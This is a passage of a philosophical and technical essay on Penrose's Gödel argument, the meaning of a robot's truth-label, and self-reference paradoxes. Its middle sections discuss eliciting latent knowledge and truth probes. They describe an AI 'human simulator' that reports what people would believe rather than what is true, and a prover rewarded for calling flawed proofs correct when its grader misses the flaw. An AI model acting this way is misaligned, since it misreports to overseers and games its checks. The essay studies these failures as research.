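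Teachers can correct a robot in the same way, which gives ☆ a public standard that an individual robot can fail to meet. But the community sets that standard and can be wrong. Between 1879 and 1890 it would have approved a ☆ on "Kempe's proof is valid". McDermott looked for an equivalent of ☆ in human practice. He considered publication in a reputable journal, then publication followed by a hundred years without a correction. Neither works, because some published errors have gone unnoticed for more than a hundred years. He added that a claim usually stands because nobody has had the time or inclination to look for gaps.

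Philosophers also object that "Say that Jones means addition only if he agrees with the rest of us" is itself a rule, so someone who denies that there are facts about which rules people follow can't appeal to facts about who follows it.

Penrose would not have accepted the community as the final authority either. He thought that mathematicians strive for an ideal that even the whole profession may fall well short of, and that they perceive the ideas behind a proof, which they express in more or less arbitrary symbols. He believed that no computation could give them this access to the ideal, which would mean that no amount of correction could produce it in a robot. If he was wrong, some computable process gives mathematicians good enough access, but designers would still have to find out whether their robot had acquired that process or had only learned to agree with its teachers.

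### Causes and functions

According to some theories of meaning, a word refers to what causes its use. "Cat" refers to cats because cats, in the right circumstances, cause people to use the word. This works for some of what a robot learns about computations. When a computation halts, the trainer sees it halt, and the robot loses a ☆. But a computation's never halting is not an event, so no trainer can observe it and report it to the robot. In training, a written argument and a teacher's approval cause the ☆ instead.

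Other theories explain meaning by function, and Ruth Millikan developed the best-known one in the 1980s. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails, because earlier hearts were passed on for doing so. Similarly, a signal can have the function of indicating something and still be mistaken, so this approach allows for error, which dispositions did not. The function of ☆ depends on what earlier marks did that made training keep the mechanism behind them. Those marks won the teachers' approval, largely because they were attached to true statements. As long as approval and truth went together, the training history is consistent with either function, winning approval or marking true statements.

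Nothing in our ancestors' lives rewarded skill with mathematics beyond ZF, the standard axioms for set theory, yet mathematicians can apply Gödel's method to ZF and find P-sentences that it cannot prove. Penrose inferred that natural selection must have favoured a general capacity for understanding, because a specialised algorithm for such questions would have been no use. A supporter of AI could keep the general idea and drop his further claim that understanding is not computational. Training on thousands of varied problems might likewise favour a general ability to recognise sound arguments, because tricks for pleasing teachers would fail too often. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how often the tricks actually fail.

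Designers can also decide what the symbol stands for. The maker of a thermometer decides that the dial stands for temperature, so a stuck needle gives a wrong reading. If designers declare that ☆ stands for truth, every ☆ on a falsehood is an error, whatever the program was doing when it printed the symbol. This supplies a standard but has no effect on what the robot marks. Some philosophers hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact that nothing simpler explains. That view might satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but it has the same practical limitation because it gives a designer nothing to measure.

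### A truthful reporter and a predictor of people

Designers who have chosen truth as the standard still have to get a machine to meet it where they can't check whether it does. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) states this problem in a form that applies directly to trained systems. In its example, an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. One component, the predictor, takes a camera's footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the plan is good.

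Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake, or interfere with the camera, and still produce a video in which the diamond looks safe. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. So the trainers add a second component, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully when people can't tell.

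This training could produce two very different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports that it is inside the vault, or in a robber's bag. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. The two give the same answer and earn the same score on every training question that people labelled correctly.

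When people mislabel training questions, a human simulator scores higher than a direct translator that would otherwise tie with it. Suppose people mislabelled ten of 1,000 training questions. A perfect human simulator agrees with all 1,000 labels, while a direct translator that is always right agrees with only 990, because its truthful answers to the other ten are scored as errors.

Kempe's proof shows how the two would differ over ☆. Kempe's method recolours a map by swapping two colours along a chain of neighbouring regions. Let K be the P-sentence "a search for a map on which this method fails never halts". K is false, because Heawood published such a map in 1890.

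1. Imagine a robot in 1885 that has learned from the verdicts of mathematicians. All its training cases about colouring concern maps on which Kempe's method works.
2. Its internal search then comes across a map like Heawood's, and the robot works out that the method fails there.
3. Its trainers ask whether K deserves a ☆. A direct translator draws on the result of the search and withholds the ☆.
4. A human simulator works out what a mathematician of 1885 would conclude from reading Kempe's paper. That mathematician would accept K, so the simulator marks it.

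The human simulator would have looked accurate on the four-colour theorem itself, which is true. Checking its marks against later mathematics would expose it only when someone checked a claim like K.

In this case the robot could show the trainers the map, and they would soon change their minds. Trainers can also use a proof checker when the robot's reasons fit into a formal proof. The problem remains when the reasons are too long or too unfamiliar for people to follow and no formal proof is available.

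Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious whether the usual training method would produce the honest reporter or the human simulator, and they want a method for which nobody can construct a plausible failure. They consider richer training data and extra penalties meant to favour the honest reporter, but argue that the versions they examined are insufficient. In their deliberately simplified test case, both the AI and the people reason with tidy networks of probabilities. They expect real systems to be messier, and see no reason for that to make honesty easier to train.

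Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one idea for separating the two reporters. Two situations can look identical on camera even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, someone has hacked the camera and stolen it. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could still give the two answers the wrong way round, or base them on some other difference between the situations. The idea is also hard to apply to mathematics, because there is no second situation in which K is true. The nearest equivalent would be a pair of statements, one true and one false, with equally convincing arguments for each. To assemble such pairs, trainers would need some way besides the arguments to know which statement was true.

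Even completely successful training would not quite secure the intended meaning, because the direct translator reports what the predictor's model contains. If the robot's search for failures of Kempe's method had a bug, a perfect translation of its internal state would repeat the mistake. The direct translator gives ☆ the confidence meaning, which is a real improvement over a label that tracks what people will believe. For ☆ to track the truth, the predictor's model must also be right.

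### Reading truth from a model's internal states

According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to investigate what a language model has learned is some variation on asking it. A human simulator would pass such a test, so researchers have tried to bypass the model's answers with a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers passing through the model's inner layers to classify the statement being processed as true or false.

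The best-known early method used no human verdicts. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". Because exactly one of the two is true, they trained a probe to give the statements probabilities that add up to 1 and to avoid giving each 50%. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when a prompt led the models to answer wrongly.

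Properties other than truth also have this structure. A probe that swaps true and false satisfies both conditions just as well, so someone has to tell the two apart afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*: for any way of dividing questions into two groups, some probe satisfies the conditions perfectly and has outputs that match that division. This is a testable form of the quus problem. When they added one of two random words, "banana" or "shed", to the end of questions, the method tended to find a probe that detected which word was there. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, it tended to find a probe for Alice's opinion. The Alice probe is close to a human simulator, although nobody had trained the system on anyone's verdicts.

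Later researchers have mostly trained probes on statements with known truth values and asked whether the result carries over to new material. Their findings conflict:

- Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes trained on simple factual statements worked well on logical combinations of statements and on question answering. Not every model had a consistent internal direction for truth, and the more capable models had clearer ones.
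- Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to detect whether a model's answer was correct. The probes failed to transfer from one task to another, and those for different tasks had little in common.
- Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, kept the content of statements and changed the presentation, for example by adding typing errors or rewording. The separation between true and false statements collapsed as the wording moved further from what the models were likely to have seen in training.

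The first two results are compatible, because recognising a true sentence about the world is a different task from recognising an error one has just made in a calculation. But a truth-label has to work for both, regardless of spelling. If a probe stops working when someone rewords a sentence, it was responding at least partly to something other than whether the sentence is true, so the failure is evidence about the label's meaning as well as its accuracy. Successful transfer is weaker evidence about meaning. People already know whether the test statements are true, so "true" and "what informed people believe" agree on all of them.

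### A grader trained on experts' scores

Models trained to grade mathematical proofs are closer to Penrose's robots than probes are. They learn from experts' verdicts and give their own verdicts on proofs in ordinary mathematical writing, which a proof checker such as Lean's kernel can't read. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a grader built by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

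A language model wrote solutions to 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the solutions: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The grader, also a language model, learned to write an analysis of each proof and then score it. If it followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's. For example, it received a reward of 0.5 for scoring a proof 0.5 when the expert had given 1.

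Because this reward depended only on matching the expert's score, the grader could earn full marks on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing faults to justify it. So the team had experts rate the grader's analyses too, and trained a second grader on those ratings to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating.

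After this training, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores did not change. Two graders can therefore agree with the experts equally often but differ in how far real faults explain their verdicts, so accuracy alone does not show what a grader is responding to. The improvement in ratings is harder to judge, because both averages come from the second grader, and training had rewarded the first grader for analyses that the second grader rated highly.

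The team next trained a prover, using the grader's score as the reward. When prompted to write and assess a proof in the same response, the prover tended to rate the proof correct even where the separate grader easily found flaws. The team therefore changed the reward so that the grader's score for the proof counted for 76% and the prover's assessment of its own proof counted for 24%. The assessment was judged on how closely its score matched the grader's and on the quality of its analysis.

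The formula shows what this encourages. The table gives the highest reward available in each case.

| The proof | Grader's score | Prover's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the prover calls it correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed; the grader notices and the prover admits it | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed; the grader notices but the prover calls it correct | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
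| Fatally flawed; the grader misses it and the prover calls it correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed; the grader misses it but the prover admits it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

Training rewards honesty as long as the grader is right. When the grader misses a fatal flaw, a prover that points it out loses 0.24, even if it describes the flaw accurately. The prover's instructions include the warning "If you cheat, we will know", but the reward can only reflect what the grader detects. Christiano and colleagues described the same situation with a human judge instead of a trained grader. When the judge is wrong, agreeing with the judge earns the highest reward.

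The resulting system was very good at competition mathematics. In its most intensive mode, it started with 64 proofs of each problem, graded each proof 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs and judged that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems and scored 118 points out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90.

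These marks are stronger evidence than the paper's other comparisons, several of which rely on the system's own grader. Shao and colleagues also report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the others the prover typically identified the real faults in its work. So on this material the grader's verdict is a useful guide to what experts will say. For a truth-label, though, the important figure is how often a faulty proof passes every check, and 24 problems are too few to estimate a rare failure. The problems also have known solutions and experienced markers, so "valid" and "accepted by experts" nearly always coincide. A high score is therefore evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't show which of the two the grader has learned.

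The experts' role shrank as training went on, and in the last two rounds the team generated all the new scores automatically. They ran the grader many times on each proof and used further checks to confirm any faults it reported. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no fault was confirmed, it received a 1. In spot checks, the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgement. But a 1 now meant only that repeated grading had found no confirmed fault, and the next grader was trained as though it meant the proof was correct. Any kind of error that the grader reliably overlooked would have entered the data as part of a supposedly correct proof.

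## When the label is applied to statements about itself

Penrose's robots may think about anything, so they will eventually think about the ☆. Their designers would presumably want them to accept that every sentence with a ☆ is true. They would also want the robots to put a ☆ on whatever they prove, including anything about the ☆. A machine that knows some arithmetic cannot do both and stay consistent.

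### Montague's theorem

Designers who can't define truth for all of arithmetic can still add a symbol for it and lay down axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* explains. Let ☆(A) mean that the sentence A carries the ☆. (Strictly, the symbol applies to A's code number.) The machine reasons in PA with this symbol added, and it has two further principles:

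- **Factivity.** For every sentence A, if ☆(A), then A.
- **The labelling rule.** Once the system has proved A, it may add ☆(A). Logicians call this rule necessitation.

Factivity expresses the intended meaning. The labelling rule is much weaker than "if A, then ☆(A)", which would require a ☆ on every truth. The rule only requires the machine to mark statements it has proved.

The diagonal lemma also works for formulas that contain the new symbol. It gives a sentence D that the system proves equivalent to "D does not carry the ☆".

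1. Suppose D carries the ☆. By factivity, D. But D is equivalent to "D does not carry the ☆", so D does not carry it.
2. The supposition contradicts itself, so D does not carry the ☆.
3. D is equivalent to what step 2 has just established, so the system has proved D.
4. By the labelling rule, D carries the ☆, which contradicts step 2.

Richard Montague published this theorem in 1963. In *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, Stern credits it to both Montague and John Myhill, who wrote about it in 1960. As Stern states it, the theorem needs less arithmetic than PA, because it holds without the principle of induction. It also holds whether ☆ is a new symbol or a formula built from existing ones.

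An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so the labelling rule would let the machine put a ☆ on all of them. The label would then lose its intended meaning because the designers had tried to secure that meaning by giving it to the machine as an axiom.

Montague's theorem grew out of the knower paradox, which he and David Kaplan published in 1960 while analysing the puzzle of the surprise examination. The paradox is about people, and ☆ in it means "known". Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, states it in the first person. He knows the axioms of arithmetic, and he knows that if he knows D, then D. Steps 1 to 3 prove D from those premises, so he should come to know D by following the proof. But the same steps prove that he doesn't know it. Schwarz points out that the argument doesn't depend on a program being able to list what he knows.

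A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested that D might be too long and complicated for anyone to grasp. In that case we would avoid the paradox, but a cleverer being would not, and a machine would be unlikely to. The same commenter suspected that the real source of the paradox is truth. If we replace "known" with "true, and unknown to my cat", the property is still factive, so steps 1 to 3 again prove a sentence D, now equivalent to "D is not both true and unknown to my cat". If D is therefore true, the cat knows D.

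### Löb's theorem

Instead of requiring factivity for every sentence, designers could ask the machine to confirm only that its label is reliable on one particular sentence, or that it will never label a contradiction. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 shows that these weaker requirements help little when the label means "derivable in F".

Let F be a formal system that contains PA, and let Prov(A) be the ordinary arithmetical sentence for "F proves A". Three facts about it are standard:

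- (a) If F proves A, then F proves Prov(A), because F can check the proof.
- (b) F proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B). Joining the two proofs gives the third.
- (c) F proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)). In other words, F can verify that (a) always works.

Suppose that for some sentence S, F proves "if Prov(S), then S". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that F proves equivalent to "if Prov(L), then S".

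1. Reason inside F, and assume Prov(L). Because F proves that L is equivalent to "if Prov(L), then S", facts (a) and (b) give Prov(if Prov(L), then S).
2. Fact (c) gives Prov(Prov(L)). Combining this with step 1 by fact (b) gives Prov(S).
3. F proves "if Prov(S), then S", so S follows.
4. F has now proved "if Prov(L), then S". This is equivalent to L, so F proves L.
5. By fact (a), F proves Prov(L). Together with step 4, this means that F proves S.

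A consistent formal system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S" only for sentences S that it already proves. Suppose a machine reasons in F and uses ☆ for "derivable in F". Its designers ask it to prove that if Goldbach's conjecture is labeled ☆, the conjecture is true. The machine can do this only if F already proves the conjecture, which makes the assurance unnecessary.

When S is "0 = 1", the sentence "if Prov(S), then S" means that F is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second theorem. The result does not apply to Feferman's Ax\* definition of the axioms, for which PA does prove consistency, because fact (c) fails for that definition.

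### Turning the argument on Penrose

Penrose held that mathematicians can be sure their unassailable conclusions are true. Three reviewers of *Shadows of the Mind* replied with versions of the same argument. *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (D. McCullough, 1995) gives the example "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If all of Penrose's unassailable beliefs are true, this sentence is not among them, and so it is true. Penrose can follow that reasoning, so if he is unassailably convinced that his unassailable beliefs are true, he will come to believe the sentence unassailably, which makes it false.

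McCullough illustrated the predicament with an experiment. Someone who has promised to answer truthfully has two buttons, "yes" and "no", and the experimenter asks, "Will you push the 'no' button?" The correct answer is no, but pushing "no" makes it wrong. The subject can still privately know the answer. The buttons could instead be replaced with probes that read the subject's beliefs directly and flash a "yes" or "no" light. If the experimenter then asks whether the "no" light will flash, the subject can't hold the correct belief even in private, because the lights show whatever the subject believes. McCullough concluded that being unable to be certain of one's own soundness is not a failure of intelligence, since thinking harder would not help.

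The roboticist Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, wrote a dialogue in which a robot presents Penrose with "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." The robot can see that the sentence is true, but Penrose can't believe it without making a mistake. The fictional Penrose objects that this is just the old liar paradox, made possible by sloppy English, unlike his precise Gödel sentence for the robots. The robot answers that he has never written out that Gödel sentence. He has only named it and outlined how to derive it from a program too large for him to read in a lifetime. The robot adds that it has derived a formal "Penrose" and a matching Gödel sentence from scans of his brain. Nobody has such scans, but the reply answers the objection about English, because self-reference through code numbers is exact and works wherever a formula picks out the relevant beliefs.

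Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, gave the most exact version, which he credits to discussions with McCullough. He assumed that a reasoner's symbol for its own beliefs obeys counterparts of (a), (b) and (c), and that the reasoner asserts its own consistency, which here means asserting that "0 = 1" does not carry a ☆. The argument is as follows.

1. If D carried the ☆, so would "D carries the ☆", by (c). That sentence is equivalent to not-D. With a ☆ on both D and not-D, (b) would put one on "0 = 1".
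2. So if "0 = 1" carries no ☆, D carries none either, which is equivalent to D.
3. The reasoner asserts that "0 = 1" carries no ☆, so it proves D, and by (a) it asserts that D carries the ☆.
4. By step 1, it must also assert that "0 = 1" carries the ☆, so it has contradicted itself.

Montague's argument needed D to be factive, while this one needs only (b), (c) and the assumption that the reasoner believes itself consistent. It does not assume that the reasoner is a computer. Penrose had derived a contradiction from the assumption that a mathematician's reasoning is computable, and he rejected that assumption. Chalmers derived a contradiction without it, so he concluded that we should instead reject the claim to know one's own soundness.

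Schwarz tried to extend the result to people, arguing that even a non-mechanical mind can't consistently believe that its mathematical beliefs are consistent if it is aware of what it believes. His commenter pointed out that someone whose only mathematical belief is "0 = 0" can surely also believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent, because this second belief need not take the form of the arithmetical sentence in the proof. Schwarz conceded the point, though he still suspects there is a real paradox. The commenter's objection doesn't apply to a machine that states the consistency of its label in the formal language.

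### Penrose's system B

Penrose answered that a reasoner may trust itself if there are limits on what it can assert. He described a system B that asserts a P-sentence if and only if the sentence is true. B may think about anything, including the fact that it asserts only truths, but it outputs only verdicts on P-sentences. B would need what Turing called an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computation can settle, so it is not a computer program.

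B's version of D is equivalent to "B does not assert D". Since B asserts exactly the true P-sentences, D is also equivalent to "D is not a true P-sentence". Like the sentence λ used to test the definition of truth for P-sentences, D is true but amounts to the claim that a certain computation halts. It isn't a P-sentence, so B never has to assert it. B is like McCullough's subject with the buttons, who knows the answer but cannot give it.

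Penrose added that the same kind of restriction works for the larger classes of sentences that switch between "every" and "some" a limited number of times. He compared this with set theory, where one can reason about sets and sets of sets, but not reliably about the set of all sets.

B shows that self-trust is not contradictory in itself. But B's self-trust requires very little, because "everything B asserts is true" means "every true P-sentence is true", which PA can prove. Penrose stipulates the intended meaning for B without explaining how B gets its answers right.

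### The same restriction on a computer

Penrose applied the same restriction to his robots' ☆. But if a robot runs a program, the restriction doesn't exclude D. Suppose that a program M prints all of the robot's ☆s. We can then write another program, number e, that runs M and halts if and only if M marks the sentence "program e never halts", which we call D, with a ☆. (A program can refer to its own number in much the same way that a sentence can refer to its own code.) D is a P-sentence, and it is true exactly when M never marks it.

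Suppose the robot knows that M prints its ☆s, accepts that every P-sentence it marks is true, and marks any P-sentence it proves.

1. If M marks D, program e halts, so D is false.
2. The robot accepts that no marked P-sentence is false, so it concludes that M never marks D.
3. Then program e never halts, so the robot has proved D.
4. D is a P-sentence, so the robot marks it. Program e finds the ☆ and halts, and the robot has put a ☆ on a falsehood.

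Anyone can list a program's marks by running it, so "this sentence is never marked" means that a search never ends. B avoids this problem because it is not computable. No program can list what B asserts, so the corresponding sentence about B is not a P-sentence.

This strengthens part of Penrose's case against Chalmers. Once the label covers only P-sentences, the assumption of computability matters, because B can trust its own assertions without contradiction and the robot cannot. But the robot's designers don't have to conclude that the robot is impossible. They could build one that never accepts "every P-sentence I mark is true" as a premise, or one that doesn't know which program prints its ☆s. Penrose thought it unreasonable for mathematicians to doubt their own methods of proof, since those methods are meant to produce belief. B can't support this claim about what mathematicians ought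 to accept, because B doesn't reach its beliefs by proof.

Gödel's argument can still apply to a non-computable reasoner if it relies on proof. McCullough took ZFC, which is ZF plus the axiom of choice, and added every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom. No program can list the resulting theorems, but a formula of set theory can still define them, which is enough for Gödel's argument. So the enlarged system can't prove its own consistency. It can't even prove that the P-sentences among its theorems are all true, because that would imply its consistency.

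### Ways out

Tarski's remedy was a hierarchy of labels. The symbol ☆₀ applies only to sentences that don't mention any ☆, ☆₁ also applies to sentences that mention ☆₀, and so on. A sentence equivalent to "☆₀ does not apply to this" mentions ☆₀, so ☆₀ can't apply to it. The sentence is therefore true, and ☆₁ can mark it. Each label can be factive, and the next label can mark the statement that it is factive. But no single label covers every sentence, and the statement "whatever I mark, at any level, is true" doesn't belong to any level. Two robots also can't each mark the statement "everything the other robot marks is true", because each robot's label would have to be higher than the other's.

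A hierarchy would not help Penrose either, because his argument about a mathematician who considers the hypothesis "I am F" applies provability to statements about provability. Koellner (2018) found in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that the argument needs type-free notions of truth and provability, which apply to statements containing them. Shapiro (2003) argues in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* that the usual restrictions either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or require assumptions that his opponents can reject.

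Saul Kripke proposed a type-free notion of truth in 1975. His construction starts with no labels. It first labels the true sentences that don't mention the label, then the sentences made true by those labels, such as "'2 + 2 = 4' carries the label", and continues until there are no new sentences to label. Neither D nor its negation ever gets a label. Kripke called such sentences ungrounded. No program could list exactly the labeled sentences, because they include every truth of arithmetic, but a machine can reason from axioms that describe the label.

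Feferman supplied such axioms, now known as KF (Kripke–Feferman). The version that Stern (2018) discusses in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?* includes factivity, so steps 1 to 3 of Montague's argument go through with "true" in place of ☆. KF proves D and also proves that D is not true. It avoids contradiction because it has no rule for inferring that a sentence is true from a proof of that sentence. Stern remarks that such a theory can't be trusted by its own standard. The philosopher Tim Maudlin defends KF by adding rules that permit people to assert some sentences that are not true. Such rules would be odd for a label that means "certainly true".

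Gödel reportedly thought clearing up these paradoxes would yield a proof that the mind is not a machine. Stern shows that adopting KF does yield such a proof, of a kind. Suppose the absolutely provable statements are exactly the theorems of some formal system with ordinary logic, and that they are all true. That system proves "D or not D", so "D or not D" is true. In KF, a true "or" statement must have a true half, but neither half of this one is true, so no such system exists. Stern doesn't find this convincing, because it depends on a pathological feature of KF. Koellner built a different type-free theory, DTK, which by Stern's account can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind is not a machine. The choice of how to repair the paradoxes can therefore settle a question it was supposed to leave open.

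In 1987, Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard worked out which combinations of principles for a truth symbol are consistent. One of their systems keeps the labelling rule but replaces factivity with a rule that lets the system conclude A once it has proved ☆(A). Montague's step 1 then fails, because it applies factivity to something merely supposed. The system never proves or refutes D, and everything it proves about ordinary arithmetic is true. However, its claims about the label can't all be true, because for a certain property it proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, but also proves that some number lacks it.

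The labelling rule can be weakened too. Myhill suggested applying it only to sentences of pure arithmetic, which blocks step 4 because D mentions the ☆. In *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, Alexander (2012) divides the axioms into those the machine thoroughly trusts and those that are true but that it may not know. He applies the rule only to conclusions proved from the trusted axioms alone. Factivity is in the second group, and the proof of D relies on it, so D is provable but gets no ☆.

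Alexander proves this system consistent by interpreting ☆ as marking whatever follows from the trusted part. Under this interpretation, every sentence marked ☆ is true, so the label has its intended meaning, although the machine can't put a ☆ on the general claim that all such sentences are true. The system's unmarked conclusions form a second grade of assertion. If designers introduced another label for that grade, with its own factivity and labelling rule, Montague's theorem would apply to that label too.

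The last repair changes ☆ from a predicate to an operator. A predicate applies to the code number of a sentence, as "is long" applies to the name of a sentence, whereas an operator attaches to the sentence itself, as "not" does. The diagonal lemma needs a formula with a gap for a number, and an operator provides no such gap, so the lemma no longer yields D. Alexander notes that such systems can be proved consistent simply by reading "☆A" as A. Factivity then becomes "if A, then A", and the labelling rule lets the machine conclude A once it has proved A. A predicate that behaved this way would be the truth predicate that Tarski ruled out.

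| Repair | Does the system prove "if A is marked, then A" for every A? | Can it mark all of those statements? | What happens to D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of labels | for the sentences each label covers | yes, with the next label up | a higher label marks it |
| Partial label, with the KF axioms | yes | no | proved, but not marked |
| Friedman and Sheard's rules | no | no | neither proved nor refuted |
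| Factivity outside the trusted axioms | yes | no | proved, but not marked |
| Operator | yes | yes | cannot be written |

The operator leaves the machine unable to say some ordinary things, though it seems to be the best option. The machine can assert "if ☆A, then A" for each sentence individually, but it can't assert "every sentence I have marked is true", or even "the third sentence on this printout carries a ☆". A robot has obvious uses for such statements, since its ☆s are marks on particular sentences. The operator's protection against D also depends on what the machine knows. If a robot learns that program M prints its ☆s, it can replace the operator with the arithmetical formula "M prints a ☆ on the sentence with code x". Because x stands for a number, the robot can then write D again.

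## What happens when the robots consider how they were built

A robot can get into this difficulty without learning which program prints its ☆s. It only has to suppose that a particular program does and work out what follows. Penrose based the central argument of *Shadows of the Mind* on such a supposition because he wanted to close a loophole that Gödel pointed out in 1951.

### Gödel's disjunction

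Let K be everything that an idealised mathematician could prove by any means, and assume that everything in K is true. If this mathematician can see that a formal system F proves only truths, she can also see that F is consistent. F can't prove its own consistency, so K contains something that F lacks.

The loophole is a formal system that proves exactly what is in K, but that no mathematician can recognise as sound. Gödel accepted that there might be one. A mind equivalent to it could not fully understand its own functioning, he said, and would mistake this inability for "boundlessness or inexhaustibility". Koellner sets out what else would follow:

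1. Suppose F proves exactly what is in K. Everything in K is true, so F is sound.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence S that F does not prove.
3. F does not prove not-S either, because not-S is false.
4. F and K contain the same sentences, so no mathematician could ever prove or refute S.

Therefore, either no formal system matches K, or there are mathematical questions that nobody could ever settle by proof. This is Gödel's disjunction, which he called a "mathematically established fact". Both could be true. Gödel believed the first and rejected the second, but did not claim to have proved either belief.

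He thought each half counted against materialism. The brain appears to be a finite machine, so a mind that surpasses every such machine can't be just a brain. And if some mathematical questions have answers nobody can reach, mathematics is not purely our creation, because creators know everything about what they create.

A program prints a robot's ☆s, so the first half is not available and, by Turing's argument, a sound label must miss some true P-sentence.

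Penrose wanted to prove the first half for people. His earlier argument had concluded that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they can know to be sound, and he noted that none of his nine critics disputed this. But mathematicians might still use an algorithm they can't recognise as sound, which Penrose considered far-fetched but not illogical. Chalmers found this possibility quite natural. A simulated brain that answers "yes" or "no" to mathematical statements is not a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert it into one, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could check that they were valid.

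### The new argument

Penrose's new argument does not require anyone to check F. Of the nine reviewers, only Chalmers discussed it in detail. In the argument, "I am F" is short for "F captures all the methods of mathematical proof that people can in principle use". A mathematician who is shown F reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On my supposition the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
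4. F′ is therefore consistent, so its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now established "if I am F, then G(F′)". F captures all my methods of proof, so F proves this too.
6. F′ proves everything that F proves, and has "I am F" as an axiom. So F′ proves G(F′), which contradicts step 4.
7. So I am not F. Nothing here depended on which system F was, so I am not any formal system.

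The contradiction depends on adding "I am F" to the system. If the mathematician had used F's own Gödel sentence, she would have established "if I am F, then G(F)". F could prove that statement without contradiction, because it could not then prove G(F) without "I am F" as an axiom.

The addition also deals with an objection Chalmers raised to the earlier argument. He pointed out that a machine might discover its own program by observation, and then prove things that the program could not have proved without that information. In the new argument, F′ already includes the identity the mathematician might discover this way as an axiom.

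### The robots' version

The supposition is more natural for robots, because somebody built them. Let M be the methods used to build them. The robots can understand M even if they can't understand their own finished programs. If M is entirely computational, a larger computation could in principle run M with every possible random input and list the ☆s that the resulting robots print.

Penrose gives the robots two labels. They put the ordinary ☆ on P-sentences that they hold to be unassailable outright. They put a second label, here called the conditional ☆, on P-sentences that they hold to follow unassailably from the supposition that M built them. Let Q be the formal system that captures the conditional ☆s. The robots can then argue:

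1. Suppose that M built us.
2. Then a program that we can derive from M lists the P-sentences to which we give the conditional ☆. These are the P-sentences that Q proves.
3. We give the conditional ☆ only to what follows unassailably from the supposition. On that supposition, every P-sentence that Q proves is true.
4. So Q's Gödel sentence G(Q) is true, and Q does not prove it.
5. We have just derived G(Q) from the supposition, and it is a P-sentence, so we give it the conditional ☆. Then Q proves it, which contradicts step 4.
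6. So M did not build us.

Step 2 gives the label its procedural meaning, and step 3 gives it the intended meaning. As long as the label covers only P-sentences, a robot can hold either belief on its own without trouble. A robot that trusts its marks without knowing what produces them is not making a claim about any particular computation. If it knows the program but has no opinion about whether the marks are true, it has no reason to accept G(Q). The supposition makes both descriptions apply to the same marks. Together they amount to the claim that this program never lists a false P-sentence. That claim is equivalent to the consistency of Q, which Q cannot prove if it is consistent.

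Suppose M did build the robots. Then step 6 is false, and in step 5 the robots put a conditional ☆ on a falsehood, because G(Q) is false if Q proves it. Their trust in the label at step 3 was therefore misplaced. Penrose concluded instead that no computational M could produce a robot with a human understanding of mathematics, because any such robot would trust its unassailable conclusions and follow Gödel's reasoning.

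### The robot that breaks down

Penrose turned the argument into a dialogue between an engineer named Albert Imperator and his robot, the Mathematically Justified Cybersystem (MJC). He made MJC slightly better than people at understanding mathematics and much better at calculation, so that it could easily take in the details of M.

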